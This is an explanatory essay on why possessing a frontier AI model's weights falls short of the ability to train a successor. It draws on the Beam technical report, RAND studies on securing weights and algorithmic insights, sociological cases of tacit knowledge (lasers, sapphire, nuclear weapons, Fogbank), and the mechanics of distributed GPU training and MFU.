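# What model weights leave out: the engineering knowledge and infrastructure needed to train a frontier AI model

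## What a weight file holds and what training its successor takes

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most of the difference between a good one and a bad one is in its weights, the numbers set during training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts until the system predicts text well. When training ends, the developer saves the final values as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough processors can run the model. American developers generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. Other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

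A frontier developer, one that trains the most capable models of its time, has both a model's weight file and the ability to produce the next one. A thief, a licensee or a member of the public with a download link can also obtain the file, but it is much less clear how much that helps them train a successor, meaning a new and more capable model.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

Beam, which the US start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026, is a convenient example because its developers described their work at length. It has 501.3 billion weights (also called parameters) and uses 23.4 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

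The gap between those two numbers comes from a design called a mixture of experts. In 49 of Beam's 52 layers, most of the weights are in 256 sub-networks, called "experts", and a router picks eight of them for each token. These figures come from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is more than 150 pages long.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest, although Beam's reinforcement learning lasted slightly longer. The weights start as random numbers. The training program feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Calculus supplies the gradient: for each weight, how the loss would change if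 that weight moved a little. Software called the optimizer turns gradients into adjustments. Many optimizers, Beam's among them, are variants of one called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, *m* of the gradient and *v* of its square. Leaving out some refinements, it moves each weight *w* like this:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the step size, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program repeats the step over trillions of tokens.

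Midtraining continues the same procedure on a smaller, more selective dataset. Reflection's engineers used worked solutions in mathematics and science, programming problems and tasks from real code repositories. They then added books, research articles and whole repositories so that the model could handle very long inputs.

At this point the model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, and post-training makes it a better one. A short round of fine-tuning on examples teaches it the format of a conversation and the syntax for using tools. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reflection trained two specialist models this way, one for coding, reasoning and tool use and one for safe behaviour, then trained a single model to match both.

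Developers run tests throughout the process, on small trial models, intermediate copies and the finished product. Before release, Reflection also had outside firms attack Beam's safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights also takes work. According to Turing Post (2026), Reflection announced Beam on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits modification and commercial use. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the weights came in a standard edition and several compressed ones. The release also included code templates for fine-tuning, tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards, a small "drafter" model that makes the large one cheaper to run, and ready-made settings for popular serving software.

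### What the holder of the weights has

Running a model is easy compared with making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, lists only two things that a thief needs besides the weights. One is processors for inference, which means running the finished model and costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

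Anyone with the weight file can work out much of the architecture, because the weights are stored as tables of numbers with fixed dimensions. Each of Beam's experts consists of three tables of 5,120 by 2,560 numbers. With 256 experts in each of 49 layers, the experts account for about 493 billion of the model's 501.3 billion weights.

Some design choices cannot be inferred from the dimensions of the weight tables. In most of Beam's layers, for instance, the attention mechanism looks back over only 512 tokens. The model would not run properly without the right setting, so a public release has to include it, while a thief might have to work it out. Open-weight developers mostly publish the outline of the design anyway. The model card for NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning* (2026), for example, lists the type of architecture, the total and active parameter counts and the number format of the pretraining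 run.

The holder can also adapt the model by training it further on new examples. This takes far less computing power than pretraining, and Reflection's templates are meant for it. The result is a modified Beam that still has any limits left by the original pretraining.

### What the holder lacks

Beam's weights take up about 1.0 terabyte (TB) at two bytes per number. A full pretraining checkpoint, the saved copy engineers use to restart a run after a crash, took up 7.7 TB.

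Data kept for the optimizer accounts for most of the difference. Reflection's engineers kept a second copy of every weight at four bytes, a common precaution because a single update can be too small to register in the two-byte format. They also kept the optimizer's state, which is *m* and *v* for a variant of Adam, at four-byte precision. If the checkpoint holds all of this, it comes to 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight, or about 7.0 TB. The engineers do not itemize the other 0.7 TB. Their checkpoints also record the run's position in the training data, but that takes up almost no space.

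An engineer who has the checkpoint, the data and the original code can resume the interrupted run. The extra 6.7 TB is of little use for training a successor. A new architecture has tables of different shapes, so the running averages for the old weights don't apply to it. The checkpoint records the state of the run at a certain step, but none of the engineers' know-how, such as why they chose that learning rate, which data they discarded or what they tried that failed.

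The table lists the main things that went into Beam and are absent from its weights, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes them.

| Missing from the weights | Use in training | Beam's version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and the tools that clean it | Supplies what the model learns from | Proprietary web-page parser, in-house quality classifiers |
| Training code | Splits the model across processors and computes the updates | Unicron, an in-house framework |
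| Optimizer state | Lets an interrupted run resume | Most of the 7.7 TB checkpoint |
| Experiment records | Show which changes helped and which did not | Results from a "ladder" of ever larger trial models |
| Evaluation suites | Measure progress on problems the model has not seen | Internal test sets, some using licensed private code |
| Cluster tooling | Assigns work to machines and removes faulty ones | Custom scheduler, in-house repair and certification service |
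| People and their working records | Diagnose failures, decide what to try next | On-call engineers, shared logbook of failures and fixes |

Turing Post notes that Reflection released neither its complete pretraining data nor its training pipeline. Reflection did publish the technical report, which describes both at length. A description of a parser is useful to a competitor, even if the competitor must still write the parser. Because open-weight models often come with a paper, it can be hard to tell whether the weights or the paper helped a later developer, and so how useful the weights are on their own.

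### Weights and algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, distinguishes stolen weights from stolen algorithmic insights by what the thief gains. Stolen weights give the thief a capable model to run and fine-tune immediately, without doing any research. Algorithmic insights are the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A stolen insight doesn't include a model, but it gives the thief what the RAND researchers call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models.

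Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before it was published would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have used the idea to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

A stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the compute (processing power), data and engineers to carry it out, and anyone else may do better to sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore go further than their own argument allows when they write that insights represent the capacity to build frontier AI, because an insight is only one ingredient of that capacity. Their study draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts and on a survey of the literature. It supports the distinction between the two kinds of asset but doesn't show how large the difference is, because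 they did not try to measure what any particular theft would be worth.

The same researchers concede in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

### Two forms of the claim

People who say that weights don't give someone the ability to train a frontier model could mean that weights give no help in training a successor (the strong claim) or that they give some help but leave most of the work to do (the weak claim).

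The strong form of the claim is false, because a competitor can copy the visible architecture and skip some of the search for one that works. A working model can also help train other models. Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company used data from existing open models in the final phase of training, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It could in principle have bought similar text from a company that sells access to a closed model, but such a company can forbid the practice or cut off the account, whereas nobody can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded.

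Whether the weak form holds depends partly on what counts as a successor. A developer who only wants to improve Beam's coding can post-train it further and skip pretraining, a large share of the work. Building a bigger model with a new architecture requires pretraining from random numbers, with the old weights serving as a design to copy and a source of data and grading. Keeping up with the frontier over several generations depends on this second case. It would count against the weak form if a group with another developer's weights and little else to go on trained a better model from scratch with a small fraction of the usual time, staff and money.

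### Compute, written secrets and tacit knowledge

A group that has a model's weights can still fail to build a successor for quite different reasons, and people who argue about the subject often conflate them.

A developer may lack compute, and documents can't remove that barrier without money and access to chips. According to Turing Post, Reflection's agreement for processors from SpaceX is worth up to $6.3 billion through 2029, and a second deal, with the cloud company Nebius, is worth more than $1 billion. The reported costs of single training runs understate this barrier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model, which left out earlier research and trial experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with an analysts' estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

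It may lack written secrets, such as code, settings, data lists and internal reports. Like weights, these can be copied without loss. Reflection has published Beam's peak learning rate to nine significant figures, which ended any protection that keeping the number secret had given.

Or it may lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot write down fully. For example, when Beam's engineers chose rules for filtering web pages, a program ranked the candidate rules. The engineers then read samples of what each leading rule would remove, and sometimes moved a threshold or chose a lower-ranked rule over the top one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records that they did this, but a reader who wanted to repeat it would still need the judgment to tell which pages are worth keeping, which can't be gained by copying files.

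The same knowledge can contribute to more than one of these barriers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe may exist as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads. Developers can also use an advantage in secrets to make up for a shortage of chips, and vice versa. According to an estimate the RAND researchers cite, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a developer with good secrets needs fewer chips. Having plenty of chips lets a developer run enough experiments to rediscover other people's secrets.

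This limits what any single case can prove. If a university downloads Beam and fails to produce a better model, it most likely could not afford the processors, so the failure is not evidence about whether it had the know-how. A fair test needs a group that has the weights and ample compute but not the original developer's documents or staff.

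## Tacit knowledge in the replication of complex technologies

Sociologists of science have studied groups that had money, materials and a published description of a working machine, and tried to build one themselves. Many failed at first, and the usual explanation is tacit knowledge, an idea that the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced. His book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is the classic account. Riding a bicycle is a familiar example, since most people who can ride can't explain how they stay upright, and nobody learns by reading an explanation. Polanyi held that scientists also depend on such knowledge.

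Even algebra depends on tacit knowledge. In *The TEA Set* (1974), a paper mainly about a laser, the sociologist Harry Collins gives the example of a teacher who tells a pupil to get all the x's on one side of an equation. The teacher doesn't add that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, or on a Tuesday as on a Monday. The pupil learned how to use symbols long before, and couldn't say when.

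### Copying a laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser runs on carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Earlier gas lasers had not worked much above half that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had a TEA laser running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. It was small and cheap. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days.

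In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed the people involved, and later interviewed their counterparts at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Several had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work that way. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody went to work in another laboratory for a time.

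The contact had to be with someone who had built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

One visit to a laboratory with a working laser was often not enough either. Builders went home, failed, and telephoned or went back, partly because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand why the lasers worked. Collins gave an example in a *Physics Today* Q&A. A circuit diagram shows a line from a capacitor to the laser's top electrode but gives no length for it. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. That lead would be too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close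 to the electrode.

Instructions could also mislead by being too exact. For a more advanced version of the laser, one laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the two British groups would have saved about six months and £2,000.

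University laboratories saw each other as competitors, so some would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing else. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always includes enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for someone else to do it. The early papers were therefore a poor test of what writing can convey. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, but Collins published before he knew how the attempt ended.

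Seven laboratories is a small sample, and Collins admitted that the field was probably unusually favourable to his argument because it was new and experimental. He looked for builders who had worked in isolation by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations, but found none. However, two European laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians with the advanced version, so a capable group might have reinvented the device.

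### Measuring sapphire

Physicists who detect gravitational waves want mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because such mirrors add less noise to the signal. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Nobody in the West had measured a Q above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. A group at Glasgow University matched them in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the group did it.

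The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and uses a laser to record how quickly the ringing fades. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, and each leak makes the ringing fade faster. Very little can make it last longer by accident. Fast decay may therefore mean poor sapphire or poor technique, and the experimenter can't easily tell which.

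The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. A Russian colleague, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging it without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece wasn't as good as he had said.

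The Glasgow team carried on because they had watched the Russian scientist work and trusted him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after a week they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford without any of the Russian scientists present.

Much of what the Glasgow group had picked up was ordinary information that nobody had thought to publish. Checkhov used a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each one. He hung the crystal on very short threads, and he used fine silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. The thread also needed grease. Braginsky's team had mentioned pork fat in a book, but the exact amount can't be put into words. One of the Glasgow physicists learned to judge it from the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. Checkhov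 sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose instead, and the Glasgow group found by trial and error that grease from only some people's skin worked.

The group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. His team used to accept a reading after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed one.

Collins used the case to list five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by working together. The first is knowledge that the expert has hidden or that a journal had no room to print. The second is knowledge that the expert doesn't mention because the two sides attend to different things and the learner doesn't think to ask. The third is knowledge that an expert can show but not describe, such as the right amount of grease. The fourth is habits that matter without the expert realizing it, which a learner can copy, also without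 realizing it. The fifth is abilities such as forming a grammatical sentence, which people have without knowing how they do it.

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) groups tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realize that anyone needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill in the body and brain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living among other people. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) notes that Collins treats the craft knowledge that is hard to move between laboratories as collective.

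That doesn't fit the sapphire case well. The two groups already shared what Collins calls the "language of science", and most of what they exchanged was detail that someone could point to or eventually explain. The distinction matters to anyone trying to keep a lead, because rivals can acquire relational knowledge as soon as somebody notices it and writes it down. Contact also wasn't the only way to reproduce the Russian result, since an Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had done so independently, using tungsten wire.

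### Uninventing the bomb

A technology that depends on skill can be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue this about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article that became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They say the skills needed to build the weapons die out when people stop practising them and train no successors. This challenges the conventional view that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is preserved in libraries. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them. The surviving diagrams would help, but engineers could not simply copy from them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction because the need to regain it slows rearmament, which might give other countries time to notice.

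Their first evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the work of designing the first atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague not to bother joining the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was ready. The first staffing plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The added staff worked mostly on practical engineering that had looked simple in advance.

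MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. Interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, in something close to an apprenticeship. One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Some interviewees had an interest in saying this, because the United States was considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that designers needed tests to maintain their judgement was an argument against it. But the minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to.

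The record of other countries' programmes is harder to interpret. The table uses dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Direct contact with an earlier successful team | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
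| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | 3 |

None of the followers reached a first test as quickly as the Americans. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, and orders from Stalin to give the work top priority. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for as many as 70 people, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

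More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, but Britain still took longer than the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a smaller budget and to government bodies that wouldn't release skilled staff. The returning scientists had also worked on only some parts of the project. A 1944 plan for a British atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, of whom over 1,000 worked on the weapon.

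The comparison suggests that contact with veterans can't make up for scarce resources and weak backing, and it doesn't support the claim that such contact must shorten the work. Most of these programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, which was usually the bigger job, so the number of years they took is a poor guide to how long the design took.

Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with full access to the written files of Los Alamos, but the two laboratories disliked each other and rarely worked together. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. Part of the trouble, though, was that its designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

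MacKenzie and Spinardi don't say whether anyone should try to uninvent the bomb. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends their idea by treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Fogbank

The United States has since lost a small piece of this know-how by accident. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The production facilities were gone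 except for a small pilot plant.

In 2000, NNSA considered replacing Fogbank with a substitute that was easier to make. It decided against this partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It built a new plant and allowed two years for its engineers to relearn the process there. The plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches, and an urgent effort to fix them failed. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

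GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute after all and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby. Only the remaining $22 million went to solving the production problems.

According to the popular website Historic Mysteries, the batches were bad because the original Fogbank needed a certain impurity, and modern cleaning methods were removing the substance that produced it. The site is a weak source for a secret material, but Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also points to an impurity, and refers readers to a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in a Los Alamos journal. If this account is right, better records would not have been enough, because the workers of the 1980s could not have recorded the importance of something they had never noticed.

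People disagree about how much of the delay to blame on lost knowledge. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation posted, NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge but conceded that retirements had made the work harder. The Center argued in a separate commentary that the GAO report showed bad management rather than a lack of expertise. GAO's auditors did blame management, and they noted that the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. But the engineers needed those two years only because they no longer knew how to make the material. Relearning it cost $69 million, about 2 per cent of NNSA's 2009 estimate of $3.1 billion for the whole W76 programme.

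### Objections

Some of this "tacit" knowledge is just secret or not yet written down. Collins largely accepts this for one of his five kinds, and the laser builders did keep things from each other. Theft or fuller publication would remove that part of the barrier. But the Canadian laser builders couldn't have disclosed what they didn't understand themselves, and Checkhov had no reason to hide how much grease he used.

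As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country that followed the United States in testing an atomic bomb succeeded on its first test, which they count as evidence against a strong version of their own view about tacit knowledge. Three of the four that moved on from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter less for developing a hydrogen bomb than for developing an atomic bomb.

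They reply that followers save time without acquiring anyone's skill. A child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle still has to learn to balance, but won't decide after a few falls that it can't be done. Countries that followed the United States knew that the bomb was possible. They could also concentrate on one approach that had already worked, while the Americans had paid for several at once. A follower's speed is therefore weak evidence that skill doesn't matter.

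The third objection is that engineers can build a skill into a machine or a computer program, so that its buyer doesn't need the skill. By the 1990s a country could buy computers as fast as the ones American weapons laboratories used in the early 1970s, along with much of the specialist equipment that the first programmes had to invent.

MacKenzie and Spinardi answer with the example of Iraq. Its nuclear programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s with generous funding. Iraqi staff searched the open literature thoroughly and bought equipment and software from companies in several Western countries, but by 1991 they still had no bomb. Above all, they lacked experienced people. The example is only a partial answer, because Israel had bombed the programme's reactor in 1981, which forced the Iraqis onto a harder route to the nuclear material.

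The objection about tools is the most serious of the three, and Collins, like MacKenzie and Spinardi, concedes a good deal to it. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against using the 1940s to predict the future, since some of the skills the Manhattan Project needed are now in textbooks and machines. Collins describes "turnkey" equipment as one way a difficult procedure becomes routine. Two Canadian firms were soon selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. The laboratory then had a working laser but had not learned how to design the next one, much like someone who downloads a model's weights.

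### Predictions

If training a frontier model depends on tacit knowledge in the way these technologies did, several things should be observable.

- Groups that work only from papers and code should often fail at first, even with enough money and equipment, and they should fail over details that the authors left out or didn't know mattered. Some able groups will still succeed by reinventing what they need. A run of easy first attempts by newcomers would count against the theory.

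- Contact with people who have done the work should shorten it, and contact with people who have only read about it should help much less. The laser and sapphire studies support this better than the nuclear programmes do. In AI the natural test is what happens when experienced staff change companies.

- Skill should decay when nobody uses it, even if the files survive. A developer that stopped training large models for some years should find it slow and expensive to start again. Fogbank suggests that a well-funded organization can recover, so the loss should show up as delay and cost more than as permanent failure.

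- Codification should lower the barrier. As practitioners turn know-how into detailed instructions, software or finished components, newcomers should need less time and less personal help, and in AI this should be visible as open recipes and coding agents improve. The newest techniques should lag behind, because a method usually works for a while before anyone understands it well enough to write it down.

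## Distributed training software and hardware–software co-design

Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use to train large models). Coordinating that many chips to train one model takes specialized software, which the weight file does not contain.

One GPU has far too little memory to train a frontier model. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of Llama-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. During training, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes (GB), the gradients 1,620 GB and the optimizer's state 4,860 GB. Activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps to compute gradients, add 5,575 GB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. The total is nearly 12,900 GB, but an H100, a widely used older NVIDIA chip, holds 80 GB. One GPU would also be too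 slow. At the efficiency Reflection achieved, a single GB300 would have needed more than 200 years to pretrain Beam.

### Five ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and works on different text. The groups average their gradients in every step, so all the copies change in the same way. Averaging the gradients for every weight moves a lot of data, but the software can send the data in pieces while the GPUs are still computing.

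Tensor parallelism splits individual weight tables across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies the input by its piece, and the GPUs then combine their partial results before the next operation starts. They do this in every layer, so they need very fast links. The method suits large tables, because a piece of a small one doesn't give a GPU enough to do.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. A GPU passes on only the output of its last layer, which is little enough data for a slow link. However, GPUs sit idle for part of the time, because the last one has to wait for the first piece of work to reach it and the first one runs out of work before the others. Cutting each batch into many small pieces shortens these gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts them at roughly 15–25 per cent of the time with four stages.

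Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each GPU holds a few of the experts. When the router has picked eight experts for a token, the software sends the token to the GPUs that hold them and collects the results. Beam represents each token as 5,120 numbers. At two bytes per number, sending one token to eight experts and back in 49 layers moves about 8 megabytes per forward pass, unless the software removes duplicates.

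Context parallelism divides a long document among GPUs, which then have to exchange data only for attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. Later tokens have more earlier tokens to draw on, so a GPU holding the end of a document would have much more work than one holding the beginning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the engineers balanced the work by cutting each document into twice as many chunks as there were GPUs and giving one GPU the first and last chunks, another the second and second-to-last, and so on.

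Developers combine these methods, and the best combination for attention layers is usually a bad one for expert layers. Older software required both to use the same combination. In one of NVIDIA's examples, with 256 GPUs, this meant the experts could be spread over at most eight GPUs. A newer technique called Parallel Folding, which Reflection used for Beam, lets each kind of layer use its own combination and raises the limit in that example to 64.

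### Fitting the split to the network

Beam's GPUs sit in racks of 72. Each GPU can send about 900 GB per second to the others in its rack, but only 50 GB per second to GPUs in other racks. Reflection's engineers therefore kept the tensor and expert splits inside the racks, using 64 of the 72 GPUs in each.

DeepSeek (2026) calculated how fast a link has to be for its V4-Pro model. Processing a token in one expert takes 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the length of the token's list of numbers and *d* is the width of the expert. Sending the token to the expert and returning the result moves 3*h* bytes, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte, so each GB per second of bandwidth can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s).

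On hardware like Beam's, the links inside a rack could carry V4-Pro's expert traffic fast enough for a GPU running at more than 5,500 TFLOP/s, but the link between racks could support only about 300 TFLOP/s. Reflection puts a GB300's peak at 2,250 TFLOP/s, so the traffic would not slow the GPUs if it stayed inside a rack, but between racks it would slow them even if they ran at a fifth of their peak.

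NVIDIA's engineers saw the same effect when they timed the standard method of sending tokens to experts, first with the experts on 8 GPUs and then with 64. On GB200 racks, where all 64 GPUs share the fast links, the time rose from 735 to 930 microseconds. It rose from 1,265 to 9,164 microseconds on H100 machines, which have fast links among only 8 GPUs. Careless placement slows jobs in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning a job to random machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

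### Model FLOPs utilization

Engineers usually measure the result as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own computation:

MFU = (6 × N × D) / (t × G × F)

N is the number of weights the model uses per token, D the number of tokens it processes, t the time in seconds, G the number of GPUs and F the peak speed of each. The 6 is an approximation. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. To save memory, developers sometimes throw away activations and recompute them later. MFU excludes that repeated work, and it also excludes time lost to crashes, which engineers track separately.

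Training Beam took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. At 2,250 TFLOP/s each, 6,144 GPUs could perform 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so at full speed they would finish in 2.8 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21 per cent for steady running and 18 per cent on average. The average is lower because the run was slow for a while after each restart.

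| MFU | Days of computation for Beam's pretraining |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 7.0 |
| 30% | 9.3 |
| 21% (Beam, steady running) | 13.3 |
| 18% (Beam, average) | 15.5 |
| 10% | 28.0 |

The real run took 21.9 days, including interruptions and time when Reflection used the cluster for other things. A developer with the same GPUs but software half as efficient would have finished training the same model about two weeks later. Inefficient software therefore mostly makes training slower and more expensive, which a rich developer can afford, though a poorer one may have to train a smaller model.

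### Comparing published figures

Developers don't all count the same operations when they calculate MFU, so their figures aren't always comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends an MFU above 40 per cent, and Beam's is 21 per cent, but the guide's formula includes a term for attention (12 × layers × width × sequence length) that Reflection left out. Beam has 52 layers, a width of 5,120 and training sequences of 16,384 tokens, so including the term would raise the operation count by 37 per cent and the MFU to about 29 per cent, with the GPUs running no faster. Reflection left it out because most of Beam's layers look back over only a short stretch of text, which made attention about 2 per cent of the work.

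MFU also depends on which precision's peak is used. In an NVIDIA benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 368 TFLOP/s per GPU on 1,024 H100s. Against the H100's 16-bit peak of about 990 TFLOP/s, that would be an MFU of 37 per cent. But much of the arithmetic was 8-bit, and against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, it would be 19 per cent. Applying Reflection's counting rule to the number of tokens processed per second changes the 16-bit figure to 32 per cent. NVIDIA also forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which a real training run can't do.

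Even Beam's own figures are hard to compare with each other. MFU was 13.7 per cent in midtraining on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7 per cent on texts of up to 512,000. Some of that fall is probably because Reflection didn't count attention, which makes up more of the computation as texts get longer.

A good design can also lower MFU. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied mixture-of-experts models at Amazon. For a fixed number of operations, the model kept improving as they left more of its weights idle for each token, up to 98.5 per cent, the limit of the range they tested. But models with more idle weights also run less efficiently. With hardware and time fixed instead, at four servers for five days, models with more than 96 per cent of their weights idle could not complete the planned number of operations. The best model had a smaller share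 of idle weights than the formula gave, and it wasn't the one with the highest number of useful operations. By this measure, about 95 per cent of Beam's weights are idle for any given token, so some inefficiency is to be expected.

### Changing the model to suit the software

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. Early versions of Beam had an attention head dimension of 256, meaning that each attention unit compared tokens using lists of 256 numbers. While moving to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, Reflection's engineers found that FlashAttention-4, a public attention kernel, gave incorrect results at that size. More kernels supported a dimension of 128, and experiments showed no loss of quality, so the engineers switched to 128 and resumed work sooner. Someone who found the 128 in Beam's weights could easily assume it came from careful research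 into model quality.

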